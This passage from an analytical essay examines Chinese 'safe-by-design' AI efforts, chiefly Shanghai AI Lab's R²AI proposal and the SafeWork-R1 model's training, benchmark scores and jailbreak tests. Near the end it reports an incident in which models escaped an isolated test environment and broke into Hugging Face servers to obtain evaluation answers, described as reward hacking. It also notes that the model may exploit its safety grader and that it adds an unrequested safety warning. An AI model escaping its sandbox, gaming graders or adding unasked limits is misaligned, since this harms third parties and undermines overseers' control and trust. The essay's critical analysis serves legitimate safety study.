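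Average scores can also hide failures. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tested agents that keep updating themselves and found that average performance could improve while some agents became much worse, because the damage was concentrated in a few sequences of updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking safety when an agent accepts an update and again when it later uses what the update changed.

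Other failures are noticed too late. Restoring an old version repairs the developer's copy, but it cannot take back a pathogen recipe that the model has already given out or the copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. The paper itself warns that even subtle misalignment in a system beyond human ability could lead to irreversible failures, including the erosion of human oversight. If that happened, people might no longer be able to order a reset.

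*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is even more pessimistic. It describes a "capability ratchet", in which dangerous abilities persist indefinitely because evolution favours more capable systems. That claim seems too strong if a developer has a clean earlier version and is willing to restore it. But restoring it also means losing the useful abilities gained since, and the longer a flaw goes unnoticed, the more of those abilities the developer loses.

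### A difference of degree

The R²AI paper lists learning from human feedback under Make AI Safe, as a correction after the fact, and also at the lowest level of Make Safe AI. If the same technique belongs to both, the difference between them cannot depend on technique alone.

R²AI contains much of what Zhou criticised in 2024. The fast model is a frequently patched filter on inputs and outputs, and the wind tunnel is automated red teaming. The paper also suggests that R²AI could operate outside another company's AI system as a supervisory module, which would make the whole design an add-on. ReSI applied more safety training to finished models, three of them from other developers.

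The paper replies that ordinary red teaming looks for failures at fixed times, whereas coevolution is a closed loop that never stops. This is a difference of degree, in frequency and automation. There is a stronger case that the slow model differs in kind, because the model that writes the answers also does the safety reasoning. But a developer can produce such a model by post-training, as the methods in ReSI do. It makes more sense to place these approaches on a scale from occasional patches from outside to continual safety training of the main model.

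Under his own version of the contrast, Russell would probably say that R²AI tries to make AI safe rather than make safe AI. He hoped that a system safe by construction would need no testing, but R²AI never stops testing, and its slow model starts out as a leading foundation model of the kind he distrusts. In the same 2024 talk, he proposed computers that run software only if it comes with a proof of safety they can check. A similar gate for model updates would let developers establish the induction's second assumption each time instead of taking it for granted, but only for properties that they can state precisely and prove about a very large neural network. ReSI's gate can be used on today's models because it requires only good enough scores on a few hundred test questions.

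## What the lab built and who else took up the idea

Two months before the R²AI paper, Zhou's laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, presented SafeWork-R1, a model intended to have safety built in. It takes text and images and reasons in writing before it answers. In a technical report that lists Zhou as scientific director, the lab offers the model as evidence that safety and capability can improve together.

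### How SafeWork-R1 learned

SafeWork-R1 began as Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. "Instruct" means that Alibaba had already post-trained it to follow instructions.

The laboratory first made three "verifiers", models that grade another model's answers. It trained the safety verifier on answers that people had sorted into six categories, including "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal". The value verifier judged answers in more than 70 kinds of moral situation, and an answer to a malicious request counted as good only if it steered the conversation in a constructive direction. The knowledge verifier marked down lucky guesses, meaning correct answers that a model did not give consistently.

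Training then had four stages:

1. The model learned to reason step by step from long worked solutions, many of which came from more capable models.
2. It practised knowledge and reasoning through reinforcement learning, and after that safety, values and general tasks together. The practice questions included dangerous requests that the researchers had reworded to disguise them.
3. More reinforcement learning encouraged shorter reasoning, because reasoning models often work through dangerous material on the way to a safe answer.
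4. Finally, the model learned to search the web and to report how confident it was.

The second-stage reward was a weighted sum, w₁R_visual + w₂R_helpful + w₃R_format + w₄R_task, with weights of similar size. Its four terms rewarded attention to the relevant part of a picture, helpfulness, clear separation of reasoning from answer, and success at the task, which for a dangerous request meant a safe reply. Because the terms were added together, good formatting could partly offset an unsafe answer, though a safe answer with the same formatting would still score higher.

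The researchers gave the model only a slight incentive to be brief. For each general question, they sorted the model's attempts by length. If every attempt earned a reward of 1, each one in the shorter half gained 0.025 and each one in the longer half lost 0.025. They did not apply this adjustment to safety questions, yet they found that training for efficient reasoning improved safety scores too.

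In the search stage, the model had to maximise accuracy while keeping its reliability, the match between its confidence and its correctness, at 0.9 or above. If reliability U fell below 0.9, the weight on reliability grew by a factor of exp(β(0.9 − U)), where β sets the speed of adjustment. Across four search tests, the share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 43 to 8 percent, and accuracy rose from 26 to 43 percent. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49 percent, but was confidently wrong 46 percent of the time. SafeWork-R1's average reliability on these tests was 0.75, below the 0.9 target.

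### The scores before and after

The laboratory compared SafeWork-R1 with its starting model and with leading models of mid-2025. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better on every test.

| Test | Starting model | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests with images (MM-SafetyBench) | 70.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
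| Requests whose danger depends on the pictured situation (MSSBench) | 53.8 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| Harmless text and image that are risky together (SIUO) | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 | 62.8 | 76.7 |
| Willingness to answer harmless questions (XSTest) | 91.2 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Human values, in Chinese (FLAMES) | 39.1 | 65.3 | 33.3 | 38.1 | 16.8 |
| Average of five capability tests | 61.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 84.2 |

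SafeWork-R1's gains in safety are large, and the XSTest result is good evidence that they did not come from refusing everything. The model also improved on its starting model in capability, but was still 15 points behind Gemini.

The model got clearly worse at one ability, following instructions exactly. Its score on IF-Eval, which tests this, fell from 86.3 to 74.9 percent, so its failure rate nearly doubled. In its technical report, the lab calls this "no significant drop", which is hard to accept because it counts much smaller changes elsewhere as progress.

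The laboratory also attacked the model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. In attacks over several turns of conversation, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless answers 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for the starting model and 81.0 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the laboratory scored the answers with its own safety verifier, the same kind of grader that had supplied rewards during training. If SafeWork-R1 had learned to exploit the verifier's errors, it would have done well on this test too. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content in some of SafeWork-R1's answers that the verifier had not scored as very harmful.

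The report's boldest claim is that the model "never" deceives users. The evidence for this is conversations with 237 people who chose their topics from prepared cases, which is far too little to establish "never".

### Is it ordinary post-training?

Logogram objects that SafeWork-R1's training does not obviously differ from how other companies train their leading models. Researchers who work on safe-by-design AI usually look for new architectures or basic methods that might be easier to interpret or come with mathematical guarantees. SafeWork-R1 was trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with automatic grading, which is a common approach.

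The objection is right about the procedure. The laboratory itself calls the method "post-training", and it applied versions of it to three other models. One was a version of DeepSeek-R1, whose rate of harmful answers on the StrongReject test fell from 62.0 to 0.2 percent. This is an impressive result, but treating other developers' finished models is what Zhou means by Make AI Safe. Sun and colleagues describe Make Safe AI as "designing systems to be safe by construction", but nothing in how SafeWork-R1 was built guarantees that it is safe.

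The laboratory itself trained for capability before safety. It gives two sensible reasons: models tend to forget safety training when harder tasks follow it, and a more capable model better understands what it should avoid. Still, a developer who took the slogan literally would be unlikely to start with capability.

The laboratory's better defence is its claim that SafeWork-R1 developed "intrinsic safety reasoning", while earlier methods simply taught models what people prefer. In one example, a user sends a picture of a snowboarder doing a trick in a city and asks how to improve balance. The model adds an unrequested warning about urban snowboarding.

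To look for this reasoning inside the model, the researchers used mutual information to measure how much the model's internal state revealed about a safe reference answer at each step of its response. The measure jumped at certain points, often at words such as "remember", "avoid" and "legal". The report calls these points "safety aha moments".

These jumps show that the model's internal state carries information about safety, but not that this information produces the safe answer. A model that had only learned to add warnings might use the same words. This is evidence of association on the laboratory's own causal ladder. Evidence from intervention would require suppressing the signals and checking whether the answers became less safe.

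Reasoning about safety was not new by then either. In DeepTech's interview *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026), Dong Yinpeng of Tsinghua University describes STAIR, a method that builds slow, deliberate reasoning into safety training. He and his team developed it after seeing OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and he says other teams had similar ideas at about the same time. According to the article, DeepSeek-R1's safety training included STAIR.

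The laboratory also built an optional system to guide SafeWork-R1 from outside. As SafeWork-R1 writes, separate models score several possible continuations, and the system keeps the best. A small gating model sets how much safety, values and knowledge count for each request. If the weights were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a refusal with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 would total 0.82, while a detailed answer with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would total 0.30, so the system would choose the refusal. On 1,000 internal test prompts, this guidance raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. That is a good reason to use the system, but it also means that the safety built into the model left much for an external system to improve.

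The published tests mostly vary what users ask, without changing the model. A better test of built-in safety would be to retrain the model on harmful examples and measure how quickly its safe behavior disappeared. The laboratory's 2026 model, Safin-1.5, can more plausibly be called a new design because it has removable sections for hazardous knowledge.

### The other SafeWork projects

SafeWork also includes a risk framework, a training platform and a project on verifying code. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, which covers how developers should identify, measure and reduce severe risks and who should be responsible for doing so. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against its yellow and red lines. By Zhou's definitions, this work is mostly Make AI Safe, because it checks models that already exist. According to a note on Tsinghua University's website, unnamed international AI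 safety institutions have adopted *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

The verification project, SafeWork-V1, is closer to Russell's idea of software that comes with a proof. It aims to prove that code written by AI agents meets its specification. Such a proof could show that a program is sound even if the model that wrote it is not. Logogram considers this and much of the other SafeWork research less relevant to the major risks of advanced AI.

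### Who has adopted the slogan, and who merely agrees

Researchers in Zhou's laboratory, including AI45Lab and Sun and colleagues, have clearly adopted the English phrases "Make AI Safe" and "Make Safe AI". Outside it, there is more evidence of support for the AI-45° law, and for safety by design in general, than of people adopting Zhou's wording.

At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at China's economic planning agency, cited the 45° law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on advanced AI safety. His praise was for the law, which a developer could try to follow using only filters and red teaming, without building safety into the model.

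The "Shanghai Consensus", a statement from that month's meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called for investment in safe-by-design research. It also called on developers to give assurances of safety and commit to red lines that others could verify. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and scientists from Zhou's laboratory. Bengio and Yao had already argued for built-in safety in 2024, so their support seems independent of the slogan.

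Industry commitments were more conventional. At the same WAIC, companies signed an updated set of voluntary promises to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, prevent risks in frontier fields, and take part in international exchanges. In Concordia AI's summary, none of the promises commits a company to building safety in from the start.

In 2026, Zhou took his argument more directly to regulators in an article for *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of China's internet regulator. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he repeated his complaint that guardrails are added too late and urged China to stop treating safety as an afterthought. The magazine gave him an influential audience, but publishing the article does not mean the regulator has adopted his view.

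### Inner safety and outside guards

Chinese researchers and engineers have practical reasons to want endogenous safety (内生安全), whether or not they use Zhou's slogan. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, explained why open models need it most. *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (赵, 2026) reports him saying that developers cannot recall an open model once it has spread, it has no external safety net, and other developers may bypass its guardrails. Its safety therefore depends on the model itself. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said that closed models carry risks too, but that his colleagues were limiting some abilities of their open models.

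Dong sees a similar weakness in closed models that rely on external detectors. His example was Anthropic's Fable 5, which falls back to weaker capabilities when a detector flags a question as sensitive. He called this a compromise because the detector also flags ordinary questions about biology or AI, and some attackers can still get around it. He thinks safety training that involves reasoning reduces the "alignment tax", the loss of capability that often comes with safety training, though it makes answers slower.

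An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows another limit of external guards. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to an evaluation. Dong interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score by means its developers did not intend, and said the models had treated the barriers as obstacles to their task. A model with better values might have left the barriers alone. But developers cannot yet be confident that a model has such values, so the incident is also an argument for stronger barriers.

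Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University, wants to combine safeguards inside AI models with outside governance. China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026) reports his talk at a forum in Beijing that July. He said scattered defences could not cover every risk, and proposed giving models a capacity for self-perception, empathy and seeing things from another's point of view, so that they could form their own moral judgements. His team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models. If the rest are latent, a developer who trains a model only against faults it has already shown will miss most of them. Yet inner moral judgement is hard to verify, and Zeng's proposal is more a research direction than a finished method.

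Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is more doubtful about how many flaws design can remove. In a January 2026 talk that Global Times covered in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (2026), he argued that generative AI has endogenous, or built-in, defects. He said the computers and operating systems it runs on will always have some vulnerabilities, and false answers are inevitable because models learn statistical patterns. He wanted industries such as power and finance to know how much damage an error could do and who would be responsible. SafeWork-R1's search results suggest that training can make confident errors much rarer, but an error rate of 8 percent would still be too high for a power grid.

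Zhang Bo, a founder of China's AI field, disagrees more fundamentally with part of Zhou's view. According to Logogram, he thinks today's data-driven AI lacks robustness, controllability and explainability, and he wants a new generation that combines it with older, knowledge-based methods. This is closer to Russell's proposal to replace the technology than to Zhou's plan to improve it. Zhang also believes that machines cannot become truly intelligent under complete human control, because they need some freedom and initiative. If he is right, some kinds of safety and capability will conflict no matter how early a developer starts working on safety.

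Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, puts more emphasis on defence. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but later said that people should build stronger shields and not dull a spear because it is too sharp. In this metaphor, the danger and the protection are separate objects, an arrangement Zhou wants to move away from. But Huang was answering a question about the pace of development, and stronger defences could include safety inside a model. Logogram notes that his academy has not produced much safety research, so it is hard to tell from its work what kind of defences he has in mind.

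Zeng and Gong Ke, a prominent scientist and educator, also differ on the pace of development. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", Zeng discusses why safety should be the top priority. Gong, interviewed in Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), says that developers cannot wait for absolute safety before moving forward. The interview's headline makes the stronger claim that failing to develop AI is the greatest danger of all. But Gong also wants engineers to build ethical principles into their designs and monitor models throughout their use. He and Zeng could therefore agree on much of what a safe model requires but disagree about whether to wait for it.
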